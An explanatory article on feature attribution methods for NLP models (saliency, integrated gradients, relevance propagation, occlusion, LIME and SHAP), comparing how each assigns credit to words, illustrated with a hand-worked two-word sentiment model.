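# Feature attribution explanations in NLP: how they work, how widely they are used, and how well they explain

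## What it means to score the words of a text

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. In natural language processing (NLP), the parts are usually words, and each score represents how much a word contributed to that output. The best-known methods are saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. People use the scores to find errors in a model, to check whether it relies on words it should ignore, and to decide how far to trust it.

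The idea came to neural NLP from computer vision. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil et al., 2014) scored the words and sentences of film reviews by gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with its input. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li et al., 2015) did much the same for sentiment networks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier. Later that year, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li et al., 2016) scored words by deleting them and measuring the effect.

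Critics object that such scores give people statistics when they want causes. The objection rests on two claims, that a "why" question asks for a cause and that the scores record only a statistical association. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. Judging the objection requires a clear understanding of what the scores are.

### One prediction

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a neural network to classify review sentences as positive or negative. The network classified "This movie is not bad." as positive.

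Before the network processes the sentence, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Leaving out the full stop, this sentence has five: "This", "movie", "is", "not" and "bad". Networks compute with numbers, so each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the network usually learns in training. Denil and colleagues used ten numbers per word in their film-review classifier, while large language models use thousands. A single one of these numbers rarely means anything to a person, so explanations score tokens instead. A method that works on embeddings must therefore merge its values for the numbers in each list into one value per token.

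The network produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. The model score is whichever of these numbers someone wants to explain, most often the logit of one class. The choice matters because a word can add a lot to the logit but almost nothing to a probability that is already close to 1, such as 0.99.

The score must be specified more carefully for a model that writes text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible for credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", since those words help to predict what follows, but if only the English prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black". Nguyen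 ran integrated gradients on 120 trivia-style questions and found that, when all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own answer tokens took 29 percent of the attribution and the question 25 percent. These figures describe the prediction of one next token at a time, so they don't measure how much the question mattered to the whole answer.

Word scores are local explanations, which means they explain one prediction on one text. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, for example by listing the words that most often push reviews towards "positive". Most scoring methods are also post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction. A decision tree is self-explaining, because the path it follows to reach a prediction also explains that prediction. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State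 of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, use these two distinctions to organise the field, but researchers disagree about where some methods belong. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, classify gradient methods as self-explaining because they need access to the inside of the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, classify them as post-hoc. "Post-hoc" fits better, because the model does not use the attribution scores to make its prediction.

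### The list of scores

For a text of m tokens and one model score, an attribution is a list of m numbers, $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution credited to token i. This list is also called an attribution vector. Madsen and colleagues stress that each list explains a single number. Explaining both the "positive" and "negative" logits, or both the first and second words of a translation, therefore requires two lists. For longer outputs, one list is enough if the whole output is given a single score. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the complete response as the model score and gives each input token its contribution to that score.

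Here is what a list might look like for the sentence about the movie. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Score for "positive" | Share of the total size | Colour on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.0 | 0.00 | none |
| movie | +0.1 | +0.05 | faint green |
| is | 0.0 | 0.00 | none |
| not | +1.4 | +0.70 | strong green |
| bad | −0.5 | −0.25 | pale red |

The third column divides each score by the sum of all the scores with their signs removed, here 2.0. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses this step to put different methods on a common scale. The last column shows what most readers see, which is the sentence with a colour behind each word. Danilevsky and colleagues found that every paper in their survey that scored features also displayed them in a similar way. Colour schemes vary. The LIME paper's medical illustration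 uses green for "sneeze" and "headache", which count towards a diagnosis of flu, and red for "no fatigue", which counts against it.

Some methods keep only the size of each score and drop the sign. "Not" and "bad" would then appear in different strengths of the same colour, and readers couldn't tell which of them pushed towards "positive". When a method keeps the signs, negative scores can help find mistakes. In the deletion study by Li and colleagues, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a strongly positive review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network did better on the review when that word was removed.

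### The same prediction in other formats

Token scores are one of the twelve explanation formats that Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, distinguish in NLP research. Four of the others recur in arguments about whether token scores are any good: rules, concepts, counterfactuals and natural-language explanations.

A rule explanation is an if-then condition on the input under which the model gives the stated output. For "This movie is not bad", Ribeiro and colleagues found the rule "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is positive". They call such a rule an anchor. To test one, they keep its words fixed, replace the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, and count how often the output stays the same. They accept the rule if that happens at least 95 percent of the time. Unlike a list of scores, a rule has a defined scope, and this one applies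 only to texts that contain both "not" and "bad". LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader could easily assume that "not" also pushes the output toward positive in "This movie is not very good", where it does not.

Concept explanations explain a model's output through a property that people recognize in the text, such as its tone or topic. Here the concept might be understatement. In one technique that Balkır and colleagues describe, a person chooses a small set of examples, such as "could be worse" and "no complaints", and the technique measures how strongly the model associates their shared property with a given label. The result usually concerns a whole class of outputs ("understatement pushes reviews towards positive") and only indirectly the individual sentence.

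A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. If a model labels "This movie is not bad" positive, both "This movie is bad" and "This movie is not good" should come out negative, so a single prediction can have several counterfactuals, each changing a different word. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a system that searches for small, fluent edits of this kind. It reversed the prediction on all 5,000 film reviews tested, changing about 17 percent of the words on average. They argue that people ask why one thing happened *instead of* another, and that highlighted words don't show what the alternative was. In one of their examples, a model completes "Ann and her children are going to Linda's home" with "by train". The edit that turns the answer into "on foot"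 changes where the hosts will meet Ann, from the train station to her home. Explaining why the answer wasn't "by car" would require a different edit, but the highlighting for "by train" would be the same.

Finally, a natural-language explanation states in sentences why the model gave its output, such as "The reviewer denies that the film is bad, which amounts to mild praise." For most people, this is the easiest of the five formats to understand. Madsen and colleagues warn that more abstract formats tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. The example explains the English well, but it may not explain how the network produced its output.

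### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep the two separate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this distinction and shares their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg treated faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. It is more useful to know how close the match is, and for which models and texts.

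The LIME paper includes an explanation that looks implausible but is probably faithful to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. However, "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. These counts do not prove that the classifier relied on the word, but they make it very likely. If it did, the explanation was faithful and the fault lay in the data.

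The opposite case, in which a model uses information from words that score low, is more dangerous. Attention weights are internal numbers that govern how much a model draws on each token, and many researchers had displayed them as explanations. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put almost no attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who inspected the weights would have thought the model was free of gender bias.

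Useful explanations can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

The same doubt applies to the movie sentence. Any English speaker would pick out "not" and "bad". But if favourable reviews in the training data happened to say "movie" and hostile ones "film", and the classifier had learned to rely on that difference, a highlight on "not" and "bad" would look right and still be false. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing highlights with those that people draw, or by asking people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, but neither check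 would catch this error.

### A model with two words

In a real network nobody knows the correct scores in advance, so it helps to have a model small enough to work out by hand. Let n be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 if it does not, and let b do the same for "bad". The model score is

score = −n − 2b + 4nb

and the output is "positive" when the score is above zero.

| Text contains | n | b | Score |
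|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "bad" only | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Without the last term, 4nb, each word would have a fixed effect. "Not" would contribute −1 and "bad" −2 in every text, so "not bad" would score −3, lower than "bad" alone. The last term corrects this, but it also makes the effect of "not" depend on the rest of the text. "Not" lowers the score by 1 in a text without "bad" and raises it by 3 in a text with "bad". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using coloured text as an explanation assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. That assumption is false for "not" and "bad" in this model.

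In real models too, the words of a negated phrase mostly do not act separately. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two prompts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute separately towards "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" contributes nothing by itself, because it can go with any concept. The paper traces the computation in two open-weight language models and finds that they mostly build a combined representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". The combination can also go wrong. The six models tested preferred the right answer on 92 to 97 percent of plain prompts but on only 45 to 58 percent of negated ones. In an older failure, closer to the example here, the sentiment networks that Li and colleagues examined in 2015 placed "not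 bad" nearer to the negative words than to the positive ones.

The two-word model gets "not bad" right, with a score of +1. A text with neither word scores 0 and can serve as the baseline, the input that stands for "no information". If the word scores must add up to the difference between the model's scores for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness, they must total +1. One could give each word half, because neither produces a positive score alone. One could give everything to "not", because it turned a bad review into a good one. Or one could refuse to divide the credit, because it belongs to the pair. Knowing the model's full formula doesn't settle which answer is right, so each attribution method needs its own principle for assigning the credit.

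## Scores from gradients: saliency and integrated gradients

A gradient is a rate of change. If the gradient of the model's score with respect to one input number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. During training, software uses gradients to calculate how the error responds to a small change in each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient-based attribution keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the score responds to small changes in the input.

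### Saliency and gradient times input

Saliency is the simplest method of this kind. The software runs the text through the network, takes the model score S, and then works back through the layers to the input. This backward pass yields the gradient of S with respect to every number in every embedding. If token i has an embedding $e_i$ of d numbers, its gradient $g_i$ is also a list of d numbers, and the last step reduces that list to one. The usual choice is its length, or norm:

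$$\phi_i = \lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{g_{i1}^2 + \dots + g_{id}^2}$$

If a token's embedding moves a small, fixed distance in the direction that changes the score most, the score changes by approximately the norm times that distance, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes*. Madsen and colleagues point out that saliency loses the sign, because a norm is never negative.

Gradient times input keeps a sign. It multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

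$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} e_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

Suppose a word has the embedding (1, −2) and the gradient (3, 1). The gradient's norm is √10, or about 3.2, and gradient times input is 3 − 2 = 1. If the gradient were (−3, −1), its norm would be the same, but gradient times input would be −1.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes most sense for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Each product is exactly what that input adds to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart of the coefficient. But deep networks aren't linear, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that gradient times input satisfies completeness only for linear models.

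In the two-word model, with score −n − 2b + 4nb, gradient times input gives attributions that do not sum to the score. Gradients require inputs that can vary smoothly, so n and b can now take any value from 0 to 1, as if each word had an embedding of one number. The gradient for "not" is −1 + 4b and the gradient for "bad" is −2 + 4n. In "not bad" both inputs are 1, so the gradients are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the inputs leaves them unchanged. They sum to 5, but the model's score is 1.

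Each gradient correctly gives the effect of adding that word when the other is already in the text. But each word receives the whole joint term, 4nb, so the total counts it twice.

### Flat stretches

Gradients can also miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, x, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 for larger x. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the score from 0 to 1, and the whole increase is due to x because it is the only input. But the gradient at 2 is zero because the score is flat there, so saliency and gradient times input both assign x an attribution of zero.

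This is the saturation problem. In text, it could arise when a review contains so much praise that no single compliment changes the probability of "positive" much. Every compliment might then score close to zero. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the flattening in the network's last step, but earlier layers can also saturate.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Let x be the embeddings of the text and x′ those of the baseline. The straight path between them consists of the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. For each number i in the input, the method computes

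$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

which is the distance that the number travels, multiplied by its average gradient on the way. A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, as it should.

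Completeness holds because integrated gradients divides the total change in score among the inputs. When α increases slightly, every input moves a little, and the score changes by the sum of each input's movement times its gradient. Along the whole path, these changes add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the scores at the end and the start. Integrated gradients adds up each input's contributions separately, so the resulting totals sum to the same difference.

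In the two-word model, the path from an empty text to "not bad" raises n and b together, so both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −1 + 4α, which rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1. The gradient for "bad" is −2 + 4α, which rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The scores are therefore 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which sum to the model score of 1. Each word receives its own fixed effect plus half of the joint term.

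The attribution for "bad" is zero, even though deleting the word would lower the model's score from 1 to −1 and reverse the output. The word counts against the review early on the path and in its favour later, and the two parts cancel. On screen "bad" would have no colour, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had ignored it.

Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input itself. For the two-word model this gives:

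| Points on the path | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| Exact integral | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a single point and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients equals gradient times input. More points bring the total closer to the correct one, which completeness fixes in advance, so anyone can check whether m, the number of points, is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent, and they advise adding points if it is further off. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output changed less regularly along the path.

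The check tests only whether the scores add up to the right total, so scores can come very close to passing and still divide the credit badly among the words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, applied the method to BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentences from film reviews. Using 250 points instead of 50 cut the gap in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. But it hardly changed the results when Enguehard masked the highest-scoring words to see how much the prediction depended on them.

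### Choosing an empty text

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare what happened with a case in which that thing was absent. The baseline represents that case. A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent.

The choice of baseline can change the scores completely. If the baseline for the two-word model is a text that contains only "bad", integrated gradients gives 3 to "not" and 0 to "bad". If the baseline contains only "not", the scores are 0 and 2. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, since their totals of 3 and 2 are the correct differences from those baselines. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example and conclude that such answers are all valid, but for different comparisons. It is reasonable to ask what made a review positive compared with one that just said "bad",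 or compared with an empty one. A reader who sees only the coloured words can't tell which comparison they show.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score. For text, they set every embedding to zero. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding would represent a word with no importance. They acknowledged that a text of zeros is not a valid input.

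Enguehard objects that the zero vector could lie close to a word with a definite meaning. So could the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, whose embedding may itself be all zeros. Enguehard prefers the mask token, a placeholder for the hidden words that models like BERT learn to predict. Because it replaces many different words in training, it is ideally no closer to one word than to another. Changing the baseline from padding to mask greatly improved integrated gradients in Enguehard's tests. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) adds a third candidate, the mean of all the model's input embeddings, and leaves the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged so that they receive no credit.

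Models that write text from left to right usually have no mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they have no good baseline at all, because they are never trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, which gives the mask a clear meaning. This is an advantage, but the path from mask to word also passes through blends of the two, which do not occur in training.

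### Points that are not words

These blends are a problem with any baseline. The point halfway between "good" and a padding token is a list of numbers that the network can process but that corresponds to no word. The network may behave erratically there, and integrated gradients weights its behaviour at such points as heavily as its behaviour near the real text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their algorithm starts at the word in the text and searches its nearest neighbours for a suitable next point on the path. Each number in the embedding must move towards its baseline value without doubling back, so the algorithm adjusts any number in the neighbour that does not. It then searches again from that neighbour, repeating the process until it has enough points. The scores still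 satisfy completeness. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23 on one set of review sentences. Sanyal and Ren report better test results than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

That advantage disappeared when Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline. Over the same nine combinations and three measures, ordinary integrated gradients did better in 26 of 27 comparisons. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than how close the path stayed to real words. Even so, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another bent path close to real words and report that it beats existing methods on almost every measure.

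Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words from the baseline to their real values at once, so the text at the midpoint may mean something quite different from the original. Enguehard's variant, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real value, while the other words keep their real values. It outperformed the other methods on most of the models and datasets tested.

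Completeness now holds for each word separately. Before a final rescaling, a word's score equals the model score for the full text minus the score for the text with that word masked. Masking the word and running the model again would therefore give the same score without gradients or an integral. In the two-word model, where masking a word means setting it to 0, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 2. These scores again total 5 and count the joint term twice. Enguehard's measurements on BERT show the same loss of overall completeness, with a gap of 4.82 compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

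### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works back from the output, but it passes back shares of the score instead of rates of change. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevance 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the token scores add up to the model score.

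The user needs no baseline text but has to choose a rule for dividing relevance. Dividing it in strict proportion to the contributions is unstable when they nearly cancel. If a unit receives 2.01 and −2, the sum is 0.01, so the shares are 201 and −200 times the unit's relevance. A common rule therefore adds a small constant to the sum before dividing by it. Sarpong and Commey note that in a simple type of network, with no constant terms, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

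LRP needs additional rules for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Their attention layers multiply two computed quantities, an attention weight and the content of a token, and dividing credit proportionally doesn't work for a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the content. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance between the weights and the content.

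The joint term of the two-word model is a product of this kind. If "not" and "bad" share its value of 4 equally, their scores are 1 and 0, the same as with integrated gradients. If "not" is treated as a constant and "bad" gets all 4, the scores are −1 and 2. Both pairs add up to 1, so conservation can't be used to choose between them.

Recent work has made LRP easier to use on transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient times input with altered gradients in some non-linear layers, so ordinary differentiation software can compute it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that such software already keeps, so programmers don't have to write new code for each network design. The rules are still in dispute. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions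 for transformers have no way to credit word positions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. It leaves the network's constant terms out of the calculation because they carry no information about the particular input.

### Generated text, cost and access

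Gradient methods can explain generated text one output token at a time. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain a system's German translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen". The method attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and".

Integrated gradients has worked less well on large language models. Liu and colleagues looked at a small Llama model that predicted the word "liberal" after a text that mentioned Columbia. The plain gradient norm highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients, with 20 points and a baseline of zeros, scored the first few tokens so highly that "Columbia" hardly stood out. This happened because the gradients were large near the start of the path, where the embeddings were almost zero and resembled no real text. Those gradients were mostly at the earliest positions, and they dominated the average.

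The comparison is a little unfair to integrated gradients, because Liu and colleagues took the norm of each token's result instead of the sum, so the scores lose their signs and no longer satisfy completeness. Across the six models they tested, integrated gradients did much worse than gradient times input on some, but about equally well on the two Qwen models. On one translation task, with a Gemma model, it did better than every other method. The baseline of zeros is still common. *Noiser* (2025) uses it for integrated gradients in its comparison of methods for large language models.

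A translator often has several good words to choose from, and the reasons for one may not apply to the others, so a single token's score is not always the right thing to explain. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute a gradient norm for the model's whole set of next-word probabilities. This norm scores each earlier token by how strongly that token affects the direction of change to which the probabilities are most sensitive.

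Plain gradients are quick to compute. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.069 seconds for the prediction. One pass scores all the earlier tokens, but only for one output token. Explaining each token of a 500-token answer separately takes 500 backward passes, or 10,000 for integrated gradients with 20 points. Explaining a single score for the whole answer avoids this but no longer shows which part of the answer each input word affected. The sequential variant of integrated gradients also repeats the work for every input word, and Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 film reviews.

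All these methods need access to the model's internals, so Lyu and colleagues class them as white-box. A company can use them on its own models, and anyone can use them on a model whose weights are public. A customer who can only send text to a model and read the reply can't compute gradients, and must instead change the input words and see how the output changes.

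## Scores from removing words: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Another way to find out what a word contributes is to remove it, run the model again and compare the two scores. This requires only the model's output, so it also works on models without gradients, such as decision trees. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all work this way. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the scores into one number per word.

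### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes each token in turn. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text x without token i, the token's score is

$$\phi_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means that removing the token lowers the model's score. A text of m tokens takes m + 1 model runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

In the two-word model, removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the score from 1 to −2, and removing "bad" lowers it to −1. Occlusion therefore gives 3 to "not" and 2 to "bad", the same scores as sequential integrated gradients. Both methods count the joint term twice.

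Occlusion can give a word too little credit, as gradients can where the model's output is flat. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent" and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words an explanation should find. LIME found over 90 percent of them. A procedure that removed one word after another found far fewer, because a single deletion often left the tree's output unchanged.

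### LIME step by step

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It removes many words at once, in random combinations, and works out afterwards what each word contributed. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does:

1. It lists the d distinct words of the text.
2. It draws a random number between 1 and d and deletes that many words, chosen at random. It repeats this until it has 5,000 altered copies.
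3. It runs the model on every copy and records the score, usually the probability of one class.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer words are missing.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which words are present. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

The formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the original near one text. If $z_{ki}$ is 1 when copy k contains word i and 0 when it doesn't, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

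$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi_k \Big( S(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_{ki} \Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The bracket is the surrogate's error on copy k, $\pi_k$ is the weight of that copy, and Ω is a penalty on complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the formula to at most K words. They choose these words with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the formula using only those words.

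LIME keeps or deletes all copies of a word together, so they share one coefficient. If a review says "not bad" in one sentence and "not worth it" in another, LIME gives "not" a single score.

The weights depend on a setting called the kernel width. For a copy that lacks a share t of the words, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν is the width. At the default of 0.25 (the software calls it 25), a copy with a tenth of its words missing has a weight of 0.98, a copy with half missing has 0.50, and an empty text has 0.0003. At a width of 0.1, the copy with half its words missing drops to 0.01, so the fit depends almost entirely on lightly edited copies.

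Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can change the sign of a word's score. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five widths on film reviews. The faithfulness score was 67 at a width of 15 (in the software's units), 79 at 20 and 70 at 35. On posts labelled for hate speech, the width hardly mattered, with all five scores between 78 and 81.

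### Shapley values

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint winnings among its members. For a text, the members are the words and the winnings are the model's score. If the words are added one at a time to an empty text, each word gets credit for the change in the score when it is added. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the words.

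| Order | "not" adds | "bad" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| "bad", then "not" | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In the two-word model, the Shapley values are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as with integrated gradients. They satisfy completeness because the changes in each order add up to the full difference between the text and the empty text. They also handle the "superb" and "excellent" case better than occlusion, because whichever word is added first gets the credit, so each gets half of it on average.

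Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the average can also be written as a sum over sets of words. With v(S) as the model's score when only the words in set S are present, and m words in all, the Shapley value of word i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

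The difficulty is the number of sets. A text of 20 words has 1,048,576 of them, and each one is a separate run of the model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP along with a shortcut called KernelSHAP. They proved that a linear fit of the kind LIME uses gives exactly the Shapley values if it drops the penalty, covers all the sets, and weights each set that keeps s of the m words by

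$$\pi(s) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\, s\,(m-s)}$$

For a ten-word text, a copy with one word left or one word missing has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five words left has a weight of 0.0014. The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output on them exactly.

In the two-word model, this fixes the starting value at 0 and makes the two slopes add up to 1. The texts with a single word score −1 and −2, so slopes of −1 and −2 would fit them exactly. Those add up to −3, so the fit has to raise them by 4 in total. Raising each by 2 gives the smallest squared error, and the slopes become 1 and 0.

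In practice KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets, so its results are estimates. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that, for decision trees, a fit gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a few random orders.

### Which deletions count

LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of formula. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that weighting the sets differently gives different well-known coefficients. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement, do not give Shapley values.

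The two-word model has only four texts, so the effect of the weights is easy to see. If all four texts count equally, the best linear fit has a slope of 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". With two words, these slopes equal the Shapley values, but in longer texts they usually differ. The table shows how the slopes change as the weight on the empty text falls while the other three texts keep a weight of 1.

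| Weight on the empty text | Slope for "not" | Slope for "bad" | Fitted score for "not bad" | Fitted score for the empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 1.38 | 0.69 | −3.08 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

The model's real scores are 1 for "not bad" and 0 for the empty text. The fit in the first row gets both wrong. It predicts 0 for "not bad", the text it is meant to explain, and accounts for only 20 percent of the variation in the four scores. The fit in the last row matches the model's scores for "not bad" and both of its neighbours, and its slopes equal the occlusion scores, but its prediction for the empty text is off by 4. A narrow kernel moves LIME towards the last row's fit because it gives little weight to copies that lack most of their words.

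The arithmetic in every row is correct. The last row is the right choice for finding out what would happen if one word were missing, and Shapley values are the right choice for dividing up the whole difference from an empty text.

But none of the rows shows the most important fact about the model, which is that "bad" lowers the score by 2 unless the text contains "not", in which case it raises it by 2. An additive explanation gives "bad" only one number, so it can't show this reversal, whatever the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear near the text. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. The first row's figure of 20 percent would be a useful warning.

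### Different scores from run to run

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. Estimating Shapley values by averaging over random orders has the same problem. In the two-word model, "not" gets −1 in one order and 3 in the other, so its true Shapley value is 1. An average over 100 random orders will typically miss that value by about 0.2, and reducing the error to 0.02 takes 10,000 orders.

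Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this kind of noise, because copies far from the original text count for less. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle down as the number of copies grows, but the number that guarantees this rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. A text with twice as many distinct words would therefore need at least 512 times as many copies for the guarantee to hold. This is a worst-case guarantee and far fewer copies may be enough, but it is of little use for long documents.

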